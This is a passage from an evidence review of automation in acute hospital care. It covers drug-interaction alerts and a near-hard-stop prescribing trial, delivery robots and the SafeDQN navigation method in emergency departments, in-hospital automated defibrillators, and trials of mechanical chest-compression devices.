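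Warnings can do some good even when people override most of them. In one US health care organisation, software warned doctors who prescribed a drug that interacts with the anti-clotting medicine warfarin, but let them override the warning. Prescriptions of interacting drugs fell by 15%, according to *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs*. Alerts can also go to someone with more time to consider them. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts for pharmacists, includes a randomised trial in which the share of inappropriate doses was 33% with alerts and 49% without.

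*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It also described one study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

### Recommendations that come after the decision

A warning has to arrive before the clinician acts, but the software may not have enough data by then. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with 35 clinicians from six US health systems. In 12 cases based on real resuscitations of injured children, participants decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For each case, they heard a report of about 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to answer. In some cases they had no help. In others, a screen summarised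 the findings, sometimes followed by recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Participants made better decisions with the summary and recommendations than with no help (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The improvement was smaller and not statistically significant with the summary alone. The difference between the two kinds of help was also not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that recommendations add anything to a good summary.

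The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. The recommendations appeared only after the spoken report, and in about a third of the decisions the participant had already moved on to the next case. Answers that people settled on during the report were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 56% in the cases without help. Because the recommendations hadn't yet appeared, they can explain only part of that difference, by later leading some people to abandon wrong early answers. After a correct recommendation appeared, participants changed a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of 203 decisions, while a wrong recommendation led them to abandon a right answer in only 2 of 71.

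An earlier recommendation would reach people before they commit to a decision, but the software would have to make it without the examination findings. A hard stop would make this problem worse, because the software could then block the team's decision while having less information than the team.

Twelve participants ignored the recommendations. Others feared that going against the system could have legal consequences or make colleagues distrust them. One surgical resident said they might be more afraid to contradict the AI in real time because they would assume its training reflected the best standard. A junior doctor in that position may treat a warning almost like a block, even though she is free to override it. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by stating in advance that a reasoned override is acceptable. Mastrianni and colleagues also call for clear policies on liability.

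### A trial of a near-hard stop

The best test of blocking comes from a study of prescribing software that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. Warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination. Clinicians often ignore warnings about such interactions, so the researchers designed an alert that "essentially prevented" prescribing the two together, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

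The trial began in August 2006 at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the near-hard stop or to standard practice. Under standard practice, a pharmacist called to express concern about the order, according to the blog post *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010). Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes of the alert, after 111 of 194 alerts with the near-hard stop (57.2%) and 20 of 148 with standard practice (13.5%). After adjustment, the odds of reordering the drug with the near-hard stop were about an eighth of those with standard practice.

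The university's review board, which protects research participants, halted the trial in February 2007, after six months, because four patients in the near-hard stop group had to wait for a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm.

The outcome measure couldn't detect this problem. If a doctor gave up on an order that her patient needed, the trial would have recorded the desired response, and some of the 111 successes may have been such cases. The measure also didn't show how many patients the alert saved from bleeding, so these figures can't show whether it did more good than harm overall. The ten-minute window may have exaggerated the alert's benefit, because a pharmacist might not have called by then.

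Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%. A review board could reasonably refuse to accept that rate in an experiment, particularly as the alert could not reliably identify patients who needed both drugs at once. Staff on an ordinary ward had up to three days to notice and correct the delay, but a far shorter delay could kill a patient during resuscitation.

### Choosing between a warning and a block

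Blocking can stop errors that people would make by ignoring a warning, but it can also hold up correct actions because the software lacks context. If 46 of every 100 alarms are true, as in the camera example with a swap rate of 1%, and staff heed 80% of true warnings, replacing the warning with a block would stop about 9 more errors and hold up 54 correct actions. The block would be better only if an error did at least six times as much harm as a hold-up. If staff heeded just 10% of true warnings, the block would stop 41 more errors, and an error would need to be only 1.3 times as harmful. The calculation assumes that dismissing a false warning does no harm, which is roughly true when it takes only a glance at a label.

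Hard stops therefore suit errors that software can recognise without knowing the patient's condition and that a clinician can correct at once. A tenfold typing error on a pump is the clearest case, if the hospital sets the limit above any dose a patient could need. The nurse corrects the number and the infusion starts a few seconds later. The prescribing alert in Philadelphia met neither condition. Whether the drug combination was acceptable depended on the patient, and a clinician whose patient needed both drugs had no quick correction to make.

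When a camera detects a possible vial swap, a warning is better than locking the syringe, because the camera would raise too many false alarms and the clinician can check the vial in a second. A warning also makes more sense than a locked drawer when a crash cart's log shows a recent dose of adrenaline, because logs from real resuscitations include tasks that nobody performed.

Demanding a reason works best when there is time to give one. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of this at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where doctors needed a password to override a drug interaction alert. On a ward, the extra step may make a doctor reconsider an order that is usually wrong but sometimes right, but during a cardiac arrest it would be a hard stop until someone could free a hand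 to type.

A machine may only need to record minor deviations, without warning about them. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* notes that clinicians vary in how they prepare and give drugs, and that many small departures from expected practice don't lead to an error or harm. A machine that warned about each of them would add to alarm fatigue. Reviewing the records afterwards could show which deviations matter. But records can also influence decisions. Doctors interviewed for the 2025 trauma study worried about the legal consequences if a patient's file showed that they had disagreed with the software.

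Hospitals can test a proposed hard stop before it blocks anyone. Before the checklist alerts went live at the trauma centre, the researchers spent two months logging when each alert would have appeared, without showing it to the team. A hard stop could run silently in the same way while clinicians reviewed each action it would have blocked. If about 2% of those blocks would have delayed necessary treatment, as in Philadelphia, a silent run that logged 150 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes another method, in which researchers turned a hospital's own error reports into test cases for a newborn unit's pump limits.

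## Delivery robots in hospital corridors and emergency departments

Hospitals let delivery robots work for hours without supervision partly because a robot that stops usually harms nobody. If a robot carrying gloves meets an obstacle it can't identify, it can wait, and the gloves arrive late. Interruptions in other automated systems can harm patients, such as when a ventilator pauses or an alert delays treatment by blocking a prescription.

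Supply delivery also needs little clinical judgement. A person decides what to send and where, and the robot chooses a route and drives there. Nobody approves each turn, so the driving is at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale, while the decision to send something stays at level 1. Most mistakes are easy to spot and correct. For example, a robot that goes to the wrong desk can drive on to the right one.

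Some mistakes are more serious. A late blood sample can delay treatment, and a robot stuck in a doorway can hold up a patient on the way to surgery. Movement close to a bed is a separate risk. The motorised crash cart, for example, startled teams.

### One blood sample, from request to laboratory

In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated robot deliveries, including the work that people do for the robot. They based the journeys on 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. The table follows one delivery through their model, in which a robot carries a blood sample from an intensive care nurse to a laboratory that needs it within 25 minutes. The staff times are assumed, not measured.

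| Step | What the robot or its software does | What a person does | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Receives the order | **Asks for a pickup and names the destination** | Not counted |
| Dispatch | Chooses between a robot and a porter | Nothing | None |
| Loading | Waits | **Puts the sample in** | 1 minute |
| Coordination | Waits | **Sorts out the trip** | About 2 minutes |
| Journey | Drives, uses lifts and doors, avoids obstacles | Nothing | None |
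| Handover | Waits | **Takes the sample out** | 0.8 minutes |
| Cleaning | Stays out of use for 7 minutes | **Helps to clean it** | 2 minutes |
| Recovery, in 2% of trips | Waits | **Gets the delivery going again** | 12 minutes on average |

An average robot trip therefore takes about 6 minutes of staff time. A porter carrying the sample would need about 9 minutes on a typical route, including 7.5 for the journey. The robot saves about 3 minutes, not counting the porter's walk to the next job or any staff walk to the robot.

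Requesting a delivery also takes some effort. Gombolay and colleagues pointed out that delivery robots don't understand what patients need, so people have to assign and schedule their trips.

Lifts cause much of the trouble during deliveries, and 88% of the Freiburg routes include at least one. Good Samaritan Hospital, near Seattle, introduced a delivery robot called Moxi in 2023. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse, said in Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that it got lost in corridors and moved back and forth in front of the lifts, unable to tell which one to take. If something blocked its charging spot, it spun in circles. Eventually a human handler had to go with it. Lapkin and her colleagues didn't use it for blood, because they would have had to discard samples that arrived too late and draw them again from critically ill patients.

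A sample can also exceed its 25-minute limit after the robot reaches the laboratory, if nobody is at the desk to unload it. A breakdown is harder to deal with because someone first has to notice it. The nurse who sent the sample has gone back to her patients and may learn of the problem only when she looks for the result.

### TUG, Moxi and Relay

TUG, made by Aethon of Pittsburgh, is the oldest of three well-known delivery robots. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes a fleet of more than two dozen at a University of California, San Francisco hospital that opened in 2015. The robots carry medicines, laboratory samples, linen, meals and waste, in loads of up to 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms). Aethon has supplied TUGs with locked drawers for medicines, and its support staff can help a stuck robot remotely. In 2022, security researchers disclosed flaws that could have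 let outsiders take control of TUGs. Aethon repaired the flaws.

Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics, has an arm for operating lifts and doors, so the hospital doesn't have to alter its building, but the robot has to find and press buttons designed for people. The company began rolling out a second version in August (Diligent Robotics, 2026). Its chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, admitted that the first "often had to move conservatively" to operate safely. According to the company, Moxi 2.0 interprets its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster and resolves more difficult situations by itself. People presumably still have to resolve the others, and a ward can't tell from the faster perception how often it will have to help the robot.

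Relay's software connects directly to the lift controllers, so the robot doesn't have to press buttons. Relay Robotics (2026) claims that the robot also passes through badge-controlled doors and corridor traffic without human intervention. The company doesn't explain in its announcement who helps a robot that gets stuck. It reports that a 2025 pilot at St. Anthony's Hospital in Florida had a 99.8% success rate at 50 deliveries a day, which would mean one failure every ten days. It claims a success rate of at least 99% for its robots in general, and 99% would mean one failure every two days at the same volume.

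Relay's bins lock, and authorised staff swipe a badge to load them. The lock protects medicines from theft while the robot is alone in a corridor. A pharmacist can still load the wrong drug, so the nurse who takes it out has to check that it is right for the patient.

Most figures on how widely hospitals use delivery robots in 2026 come from the robot companies. Serve Robotics (2026), which announced in January that it would buy Diligent, counted nearly 100 Moxi robots in more than 25 hospitals and over 1.25 million deliveries. Relay Robotics counts more than a million deliveries worldwide, but its customers include hotels. Individual fleets are small. CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* reports three Moxis at the 900-bed Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and eight at a 528-bed hospital in Rochester, New York.

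Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi. Five confirmed that they still used it, and the others didn't respond. Good Samaritan stopped using it in July 2024, and Tacoma General, a hospital in the same group, stopped in August 2025.

### A robot that moves only empty beds

The German company Neura Robotics launched a robot on 30 September 2026 that moves hospital beds, but only empty ones, according to PYMNTS. This limit removes many of the ways the robot could hurt a patient. With an empty bed, there is no patient who could fall and no drip line to pull out, and the robot can stop anywhere without stranding a sick person in a corridor.

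Because the limit is set in advance, staff don't have to supervise the whole journey to protect a patient in the bed. They only have to check at the start that the bed is empty. The drawback is that porters still have to move every occupied bed, including urgent ones.

### Welcome on one ward and resented on another

The same robot, with the same abilities, can be useful on only some of a hospital's wards. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. The robot was a TUG, according to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a New Scientist article copied on the blog Bakadesuyo. One worker on the postnatal ward called it "my buddy", while staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying.

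*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010) summarises the reasons. The robot worked to a fixed timetable, couldn't adapt to anything urgent, and needed a person to load the linen. Oncology staff dealt with frequent emergencies and often had to drop a task to take a patient to the operating room, and the linen didn't move if nobody was there to load it. Emergencies were less common on the postnatal ward, where a maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients was always available to load the robot.

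The wards differed in whether someone had time for the human part of the job. More autonomous driving wouldn't have helped the oncology staff much, because the robot would still have arrived when they were busy. A robot that came on request would suit them better, though someone would then have to make the requests. Emergency departments are at least as unpredictable as the oncology ward, so a hospital that wants robots there should probably assign the loading to someone who doesn't also look after patients.

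This explanation comes from observation in a single hospital. The two wards also differed in their patients and in the strain on their staff, and the study can't separate these influences. Aethon used the findings to improve the robot, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*.

### Steering around urgent care

A robot can do harm in an emergency department just by taking the shortest route. When the rooms are full, staff often treat patients in the corridors, and a robot that drives through a resuscitation gets in the way of people who can't stop. *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department* (Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) presents SafeDQN, a navigation program designed to avoid such interruptions. It estimates each patient's acuity (how urgently ill they are) without access to medical records.

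The estimate relies on two things that emergency staff and the medical literature suggested: very sick patients tend to have more people around them, and those people move faster. The program combines them in a score:

acuity score = average motion × number of people ÷ (1 + number of patients under treatment in the department)

The first two values come from a video of the team. In an invented example, the department has 10 patients. Six people are treating one patient, with a motion value of 0.9, so that patient's score is 0.9 × 6 ÷ 11, or about 0.49. Two people are working calmly on another patient, with a motion value of 0.3, so that patient's score is about 0.05.

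Under this formula, if the department fills up to 20 patients, the first patient's score falls to about 0.26, although he is just as ill and his team is just as busy. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a department with many very sick patients may need a higher threshold for "high acuity", so that the robot can still find a way through. Together, the lower score and the higher threshold could remove a patient's protection on the most crowded nights.

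SafeDQN learns its routes by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It represents the department as a grid of squares. The program gains 1 point for reaching the destination and loses 0.04 for an ordinary step. It loses 0.15 for entering a square where staff are treating a low-acuity patient, or 0.30 if the patient is high-acuity. It also loses 0.25 for returning to a square and 0.75 for entering the area of a patient room.

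These penalties discourage the robot from disturbing a team but don't forbid it. The penalty for passing a high-acuity patient is 0.26 more than for an ordinary step so, ignoring any discount for later rewards, a detour is worthwhile if it adds six squares (0.24) or fewer, but not if it adds eight (0.32). Passing two low-acuity patients is penalized as much as passing one high-acuity patient. These numbers amount to a clinical policy, and a hospital that used the program would have to decide whether it agreed with them. It might prefer a rule that the robot must wait or turn back, however long the detour.

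Taylor and colleagues tested SafeDQN on four simulated maps and compared it with a random walk and two standard methods for finding short paths, A* and Dijkstra's algorithm. SafeDQN's benefit was clearest on one of the two harder maps, when the program estimated motion by tracking distinctive points in the video. In that case it averaged 0.3 high-acuity penalties per trip, compared with 1.0 for A* and 1.5 for Dijkstra. In the other seven combinations of map and motion estimate, the two standard methods averaged at most 0.3 and SafeDQN at most 0.1, so there was little disturbance to prevent.

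The researchers also report that SafeDQN found significantly shorter paths than both standard methods. This would be impossible on identical trips, because Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path. The published averages across all the maps are practically equal, at 11.4 steps for SafeDQN, 11.4 for Dijkstra and 11.5 for A*. SafeDQN's safer routes therefore aren't shorter, but they seem to add little distance.

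In an example from Taylor's slides for SEANavBench (2022), a workshop on robot navigation, all three methods found a route of 22 steps. A* passed two high-acuity patients and one low-acuity patient, while SafeDQN passed one high-acuity patient and three low-acuity ones. Under the paper's scoring, the penalties for passing patients total exactly 0.75 on each route. SafeDQN's route scores slightly better only because it has one fewer ordinary step, and ordinary steps also carry a penalty. Clinicians again need to judge whether it is better to disturb one fewer high-acuity patient and two more low-acuity ones.

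A more basic problem is that nobody checked the acuity estimates against real patients. The researchers used 689 YouTube clips, many from television documentaries, and classified them as high or low acuity by the number of people in them. The simulation shows that the program can avoid crowded beds, but not that crowded beds are the urgent ones. The program could rate a stroke patient lying still with one nurse beside him as low acuity, and a stable patient surrounded by students as high acuity.

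The first mistake is the dangerous one, because avoiding the students only delays the delivery a little. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a real department would also have blocked views, poor images and privacy concerns about cameras. They planned to test the program on a physical robot in a medical training centre. A hospital could rely less on video by giving staff a button that closes a corridor to robots, so they could override the robot before it arrives.

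### How much staff time the robots save

Companies and hospitals justify delivery robots mainly by the staff time they free for patients. Relay Robotics expects two robots in Winter Haven, Florida, to make more than 500 deliveries a month and save more than 150 clinical hours. RTVI reports that, by the city's count, six robots in two Moscow hospitals made over 4,500 deliveries in three months and saved nearly 3,000 hours. Neura projects that one bed robot will return more than 1,300 hours a year to patient care.

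| Claim | Deliveries | Hours saved | Minutes saved per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay in Winter Haven, company projection | Over 500 a month | Over 150 a month | About 18 |
| Moscow pilot, city's count | Over 4,500 in three months | Nearly 3,000 | About 40 |

Both figures look high. A medical assistant in Indiana used to make 10 to 15 trips a day to the laboratory and spent at least 90 minutes on them, according to a company release that PYMNTS cites. That is about 6 to 9 minutes per trip. The Moscow robots covered a little over 2,000 kilometres, or about 450 metres per delivery. At the walking speed in Siwek and Świetlicka's model, a person would walk that distance in about 6 minutes, or 12 there and back. A saving of 40 minutes is possible only if staff also used to wait a long time, or if the city counted something besides the walk.

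Such estimates also tend to leave out the work that robots create. When Siwek and Świetlicka included it, adding two robots to a simulated team of porters raised the share of late deliveries from 6.6% to 7.0%, and the share of urgent deliveries that were late from 3.8% to 4.6%. Helping the robots took staff 56 minutes a day per 100 beds. The porters' total time in idle periods of ten minutes or more, which they might have used for something else, fell by 11.5 minutes.

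The rule for assigning deliveries explains part of this. It gave a job to a robot only when no porter was free, but the robot then needed a porter to load it. In a later version of the model, the researchers tried a rule that could choose a robot while porters were idle, but this brought no consistent improvement either. Lift capacity had a far larger effect. In one scenario without robots, doubling it from two to four cut late deliveries from 55% to 3%. In another scenario, with the larger lift capacity and fewer porters, robots made about 275 of some 11,000 deliveries, and the share of late deliveries rose by 1.28 percentage points. That is about 140 more late deliveries, or roughly one for every two robot trips.

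These results depend on staffing, deadlines and handling times that the researchers had to assume, so they don't predict what would happen in Freiburg or anywhere else. The model also has porters do all the loading and carrying. In a hospital where nurses carry samples themselves, a robot could spare them a walk that the model doesn't include. But the nurses would probably also have to load the robot, which would take time away from their patients.

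Reports from hospitals are mixed. Managers at Cedars-Sinai and Rochester spoke well of Moxi to CBS News, though they had also chosen to keep it. Nurses at Good Samaritan and Tacoma General told Proof News that they already had pneumatic tubes, which carry small items through the building by air pressure. Thomaz replied that tubes can't take bulky loads or make several stops. Relay Robotics' announcement likewise describes one of its Winter Haven robots as a way to reach wings without tubes. The time a robot saves therefore depends on what it replaces, and a robot that replaces a working tube may save none.

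Stephanie Jesso of Binghamton University looked at Reddit posts about Moxi, and all 19 users who described direct experience with it were negative, Proof News reports. People with complaints are more likely to post, so this can't show how common such experiences are. Laurel Riek, who designs hospital robots and worked with Taylor on SafeDQN, explained the problem more generally to Proof News, saying that workers end up "babysitting" robots, for example by charging them or freeing them when they get stuck. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, pointed out that a nurse walking down a corridor may hear a patient gasp or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor, and a delivery robot won't. A count of saved minutes would leave out this loss.

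The University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands uses robots to transport goods, mop floors and distribute medicine, but Reinoud Bokkers, a radiologist there, told an audience that "We have no real proof that it works", according to IO+'s *Can robots help hospitals treat ten times more patients?* (2026). At the same event, the health economist Sopany Saing said that saving time doesn't always save money, and that it pays off only if staff use the minutes they gain.

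The robots also have to save a lot of staff time to cover their cost. Serve Robotics expects annual sales of $200,000 to $400,000 from each hospital with Moxi. If an hour of staff time costs $60 (an assumed figure), the lower amount would pay for about 3,300 hours a year, or 9 hours a day. The robots would have to make about 30 deliveries a day to save that much time if each delivery saved 18 minutes, or more than 180 if each saved only 3 minutes, as in the blood sample example.

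## Automated defibrillators and chest-compression machines

Two machines already do part of the team's work at a cardiac arrest, although people rarely call them robots. An automated external defibrillator (AED) reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and determines whether a shock would help. A mechanical compression device does chest compressions in place of a person. Researchers have measured how many patients survived when these machines were used, as well as time saved and workload ratings.

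### Three grades of defibrillator

A shock helps only with some heart rhythms. In ventricular fibrillation the heart muscle quivers, and in pulseless ventricular tachycardia it beats too fast to pump blood. Clinicians call these rhythms shockable because a shock can stop them and let a normal rhythm return. A shock doesn't help with asystole, in which the heart has no electrical activity, or with pulseless electrical activity, in which the electrical signal looks orderly but the heart isn't pumping. Patients with these rhythms need compressions, adrenaline and treatment of whatever stopped the heart.

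| Grade | Who reads the rhythm | Who decides on a shock | Who delivers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Clinician, from a screen | Clinician | Clinician |
| Semi-automatic | Machine | Machine advises, person may decline | Person, by pressing a button |
| Fully automatic | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Most AEDs are semi-automatic, which puts them at level 5 on the ten-level scale. The user can withhold an advised shock by not pressing the button, but pressing it does nothing if the device detects no shockable rhythm. This is a useful safeguard when the user is a bystander. A doctor who disagrees with the device's analysis has to switch to manual mode, if the device has one.

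Before pressing the button, the person checks that nobody is touching the patient and that the patient is unconscious, because the pads don't detect either. The press can't be a check on the machine's reading, since AEDs are meant for people who can't read a heart rhythm.

*Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* (Ali, Bloom and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial at a veterans' hospital in Atlanta. It randomly assigned 192 patients to ordinary heart monitoring or to monitoring plus a fully automatic defibrillator, which can give a shock without waiting for a clinician. The 95 patients assigned the defibrillator wore it throughout their stay, for a total of 3,655 hours. It treated one episode of a dangerous rhythm, 47 seconds after the episode began, and most of that time was a programmed delay. The normal rhythm lasted ten seconds before the dangerous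 one came back.

The device also gave two wrong shocks. It shocked one patient while he was eating an apple, after it registered ventricular fibrillation while the ward's own monitor showed a normal rhythm. His heart signal was weak, which the trial's entry rules were meant to exclude. The other patient set off the shock deliberately. Neither man had other complications. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports monitoring "without delivery of inappropriate shocks" and calls the device safe. Two wrong shocks in 3,655 hours would mean one every two or three days on a ward with 30 such patients, though two events are far too few for a reliable rate.

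Anyone who had to press a button to deliver the shock would have seen that the first man was eating. But a patient whose heart stops at night may have nobody beside him, and waiting for someone to press the button would delay the shock. In the same period, patients elsewhere in the hospital waited an average of 230 seconds for a shock.

### Automated defibrillators on hospital wards

Hospitals bought AEDs for ordinary wards so that the nurse who found a patient could give a shock before the resuscitation team arrived. *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital* (Stewart, 2018) reports that the American Heart Association, which publishes the main US resuscitation guidelines, formally endorsed this use in 2000, extrapolating from success outside hospitals. The association's own task force acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for it.

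*Automated external defibrillators and survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Chan, Krumholz and colleagues, 2010) analysed 11,695 cardiac arrests that occurred at 204 US hospitals between 2000 and 2008. Staff used an AED in 4,515 of them. The table gives the share of patients who left hospital alive.

| First rhythm | Patients | Survival with AED | Survival without AED | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
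|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-shockable | 9,616 | 10.4% | 15.4% | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.83) |
| Shockable | 2,079 | 38.4% | 39.8% | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
| All | 11,695 | 16.3% | 19.3% | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) |

Using an AED made no difference for patients with a shockable rhythm, and patients with other rhythms did worse when an AED was used. The raw gap of 3 percentage points understates the problem, because the percentages imply that about 21% of the AED patients had a shockable rhythm, compared with 16% of the rest, which should have given the AED group better results overall.

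Chan's explanation is that the machine interrupts compressions. Pushing on the chest disturbs the electrical signal, so everyone has to stop while the AED reads it. The interruption can last up to 45 or 50 seconds, according to MDedge's *AHA*, a report from the conference where he presented the study. Lapostolle, Agostinucci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cardiac Arrest* that when compressions stop for even a few seconds, pressure in the aorta collapses and takes several more seconds to rebuild. Patients with a non-shockable rhythm have their compressions interrupted but get no shock.

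Cardiovascular Business reports two further findings that fit this account. Among patients with non-shockable rhythms whose hearts restarted, restarting took longer when staff had used an AED. The difference in survival also appeared within 24 hours, which suggests that it came from the resuscitation rather than later care. An earlier experiment on pigs with prolonged ventricular fibrillation had linked the AED's longer delay before the first compression to a worse outcome, according to HospiMedica's *Manual Defibrillators Outperform AEDs in Animal Study* (2003).

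If the device caused the whole adjusted difference, it led to roughly 130 additional deaths among some 3,560 patients with non-shockable rhythms. But the patients were not randomly assigned, and in 2013 the American Heart Association suggested that hospitals had probably put AEDs where the resuscitation team was slower to arrive. Stewart replies that Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in monitored and unmonitored units. They also found it after matching patients by the unit where the arrest happened.

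Matching patients by unit accounts for delays in reaching some units, but not for which staff were at the bedside. On the same ward, a doctor who can read a heart rhythm may use manual mode while a nurse on her own uses the AED, and the doctor's patients may do better for reasons other than the device. A patient revived by the first minute of compressions never needs an AED, so he may count as a survivor without one.

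### Later evidence from Denmark

Stewart reports that the results of two single-hospital studies were consistent with Chan's. Stewart also thinks a randomised trial is practically impossible, because hospitals without AEDs are now rare and researchers couldn't make untrained nurses wait for someone who can use a manual device. The most favourable earlier result came from a hospital where survival after shockable arrests rose from 2.2% (4 of 176) to 15.6% (10 of 64). The hospital had introduced AEDs together with an intensive training programme, and either could explain the rise.

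Danish data are more favourable to early use, though they come from a different comparison. *Distribution and use of automated external defibrillators* (Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2022) covered 3,204 cardiac arrests in hospitals. Hearts restarted more often when someone had checked the rhythm before the team arrived (relative risk 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.46). The relative risk was 1.19 (1.00 to 1.41) with a manual device and 1.09 (0.84 to 1.41) with an AED, a difference that could easily be chance. The outcome was whether the heart restarted, and many patients whose hearts restart die later.

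For AEDs alone, the estimate was 1.59 with shockable rhythms and 0.96 with the others. This pattern would be expected if AEDs help only patients they can shock, but the confidence intervals are too wide to establish it. Stærk and colleagues suggest that another reason manual defibrillators might do better is that people who can use them can usually give adrenaline too, and may do so as soon as they see that a shock won't help.

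A newer study by Nettinger and colleagues (2025) used recordings from the defibrillators. With manual devices, pauses were 3.2 seconds shorter for reading the rhythm and 7.9 seconds shorter around a shock, according to Medical Dialogues' *Electrifying Insights* (2025). These differences are much smaller than the 45 seconds Chan described, so the harm may be smaller with current devices and training.

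The two accounts of the Danish study differ on accuracy. Medical Dialogues reports that AEDs recognised every shockable rhythm, while people with manual devices recognised 78.4%. The Research Center for Emergency Medicine's *Manual vs. Automated Defibrillators?*, a summary by researchers who took part in the study, finds no difference in accuracy and concludes that the study supports using AEDs in the first phase of an arrest. If the 78.4% figure is right, clinicians read rhythms faster than AEDs but miss about one shockable rhythm in five, and each miss delays a shock.

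Engineers may be able to eliminate the pause in compressions for rhythm analysis. Jekova, Ménétré and colleagues (2024) used recordings from 2,838 resuscitations outside hospitals to develop a program that reads the rhythm while compressions continue. If such a program works reliably in hospital, the main argument against automatic analysis there would be much weaker.

### Security guards, ward nurses and resuscitation teams

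AEDs have their best results where nobody else could give a shock. In a 2000 study recounted by Lapostolle and colleagues, security officers in Las Vegas casinos learned to use them, and 38% of the people who collapsed survived. In most countries, survival after cardiac arrest outside hospital is below 10%. A guard who can't read a heart rhythm has no manual alternative to an AED, whereas a resuscitation team can already read the rhythm and gets the same answer from the machine after a longer pause.

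Casinos and wards differ not only in skill but also in how many arrests have a shockable rhythm. The share is 45% to 71% in some settings outside hospital, compared with 18% in Chan's study. According to ECRI's *Automated External Defibrillators*, each minute before a normal rhythm returns lowers the chance of survival by 3% to 4%, even with compressions. For a rough calculation, suppose an AED saves three minutes, the median time a Danish team takes to arrive, and so raises survival by about 10 percentage points for patients with shockable rhythms. Suppose also that the machine causes all of Chan's adjusted difference, and so lowers survival by about 3.7 points for everyone else.

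| Shockable patients per 100 arrests | Lives gained | Lives lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (hospital) | 1.8 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| 60 (some public places) | 6.0 | 1.5 | +4.5 |

The same AED would do harm in one place and good in the other even if its users were equally skilled in both. Chan's result for shockable rhythms is the stronger evidence that skill matters. An AED could have helped these patients, but survival was the same without one, presumably because hospital staff gave the shock about as soon by other means.

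Not all hospital staff are experts. A nurse on a quiet ward may see so few arrests that her skill at reading a heart rhythm is closer to the casino guard's than to an intensive care doctor's. Peter Thompson, an Australian cardiologist quoted in InSight+'s *Hospital heart attack findings a shock* (2010), said that critical care areas with well-trained staff don't need AEDs, and contrasted them with remote wards and outpatient areas. Stewart questions whether ward nurses need the machine, because nobody has shown that they can't learn to recognise ventricular fibrillation. Training them might allow an early shock without the long pause.

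In an editorial on Chan's study, David Haines proposed letting the level of automation depend on who is present. According to Cardiovascular Business, he would have less-trained staff use the automatic mode and switch to manual as soon as the advanced team arrives. The switch has to be quick. In Denmark, Stærk and colleagues found that the AED's pads plugged straight into the manual defibrillator at only a third of hospitals. More than half needed an adaptor, and at four hospitals the team had to replace the pads during resuscitation.

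### Machines that compress the chest

A compression machine automates much less judgement than an AED. A person decides to use it, fits it to the patient, and starts and stops it. Once started, it compresses the chest at a set rate and depth, using either a piston over the breastbone (the LUCAS) or a wide band that tightens around the chest (the AutoPulse).

The case for chest-compression machines looked strong. People tire quickly when giving compressions, and Lapostolle and colleagues cite a study in which the share of correct compressions fell from 92% in the first minute to 39% in the third, often without the rescuer noticing. Machines don't tire, and in animals they produced better blood flow to the heart and brain than manual compressions did.

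Researchers then ran large randomised trials on patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. The review *Mechanical CPR* lists an early trial by Hallstrom and colleagues and three later ones, CIRC, LINC and PARAMEDIC, published in 2014 and 2015.

| Trial | Machine | Patients | Result with the machine compared with hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallstrom and colleagues | Band | 1,071 | 5.8% left hospital alive, against 9.9% |
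| CIRC | Band | 4,231 | About 9% survived, against 11% |
| LINC | Piston | 2,500 planned | No significant difference in survival or brain function |
| PARAMEDIC | Piston | About 4,000 planned | No significant difference in survival, worse brain function |

The CIRC percentages come from Lapostolle and colleagues. They don't name the trial and they describe its machine as a piston, but its size and result match CIRC. *Application of mechanical cardiopulmonary resuscitation devices and their value*, an analysis of German registry data, reports that fewer patients in CIRC's machine group were alive at 24 hours, though discharge rates were equal. LINC didn't test compressions alone, because its machine group could also receive shocks while the piston kept going.

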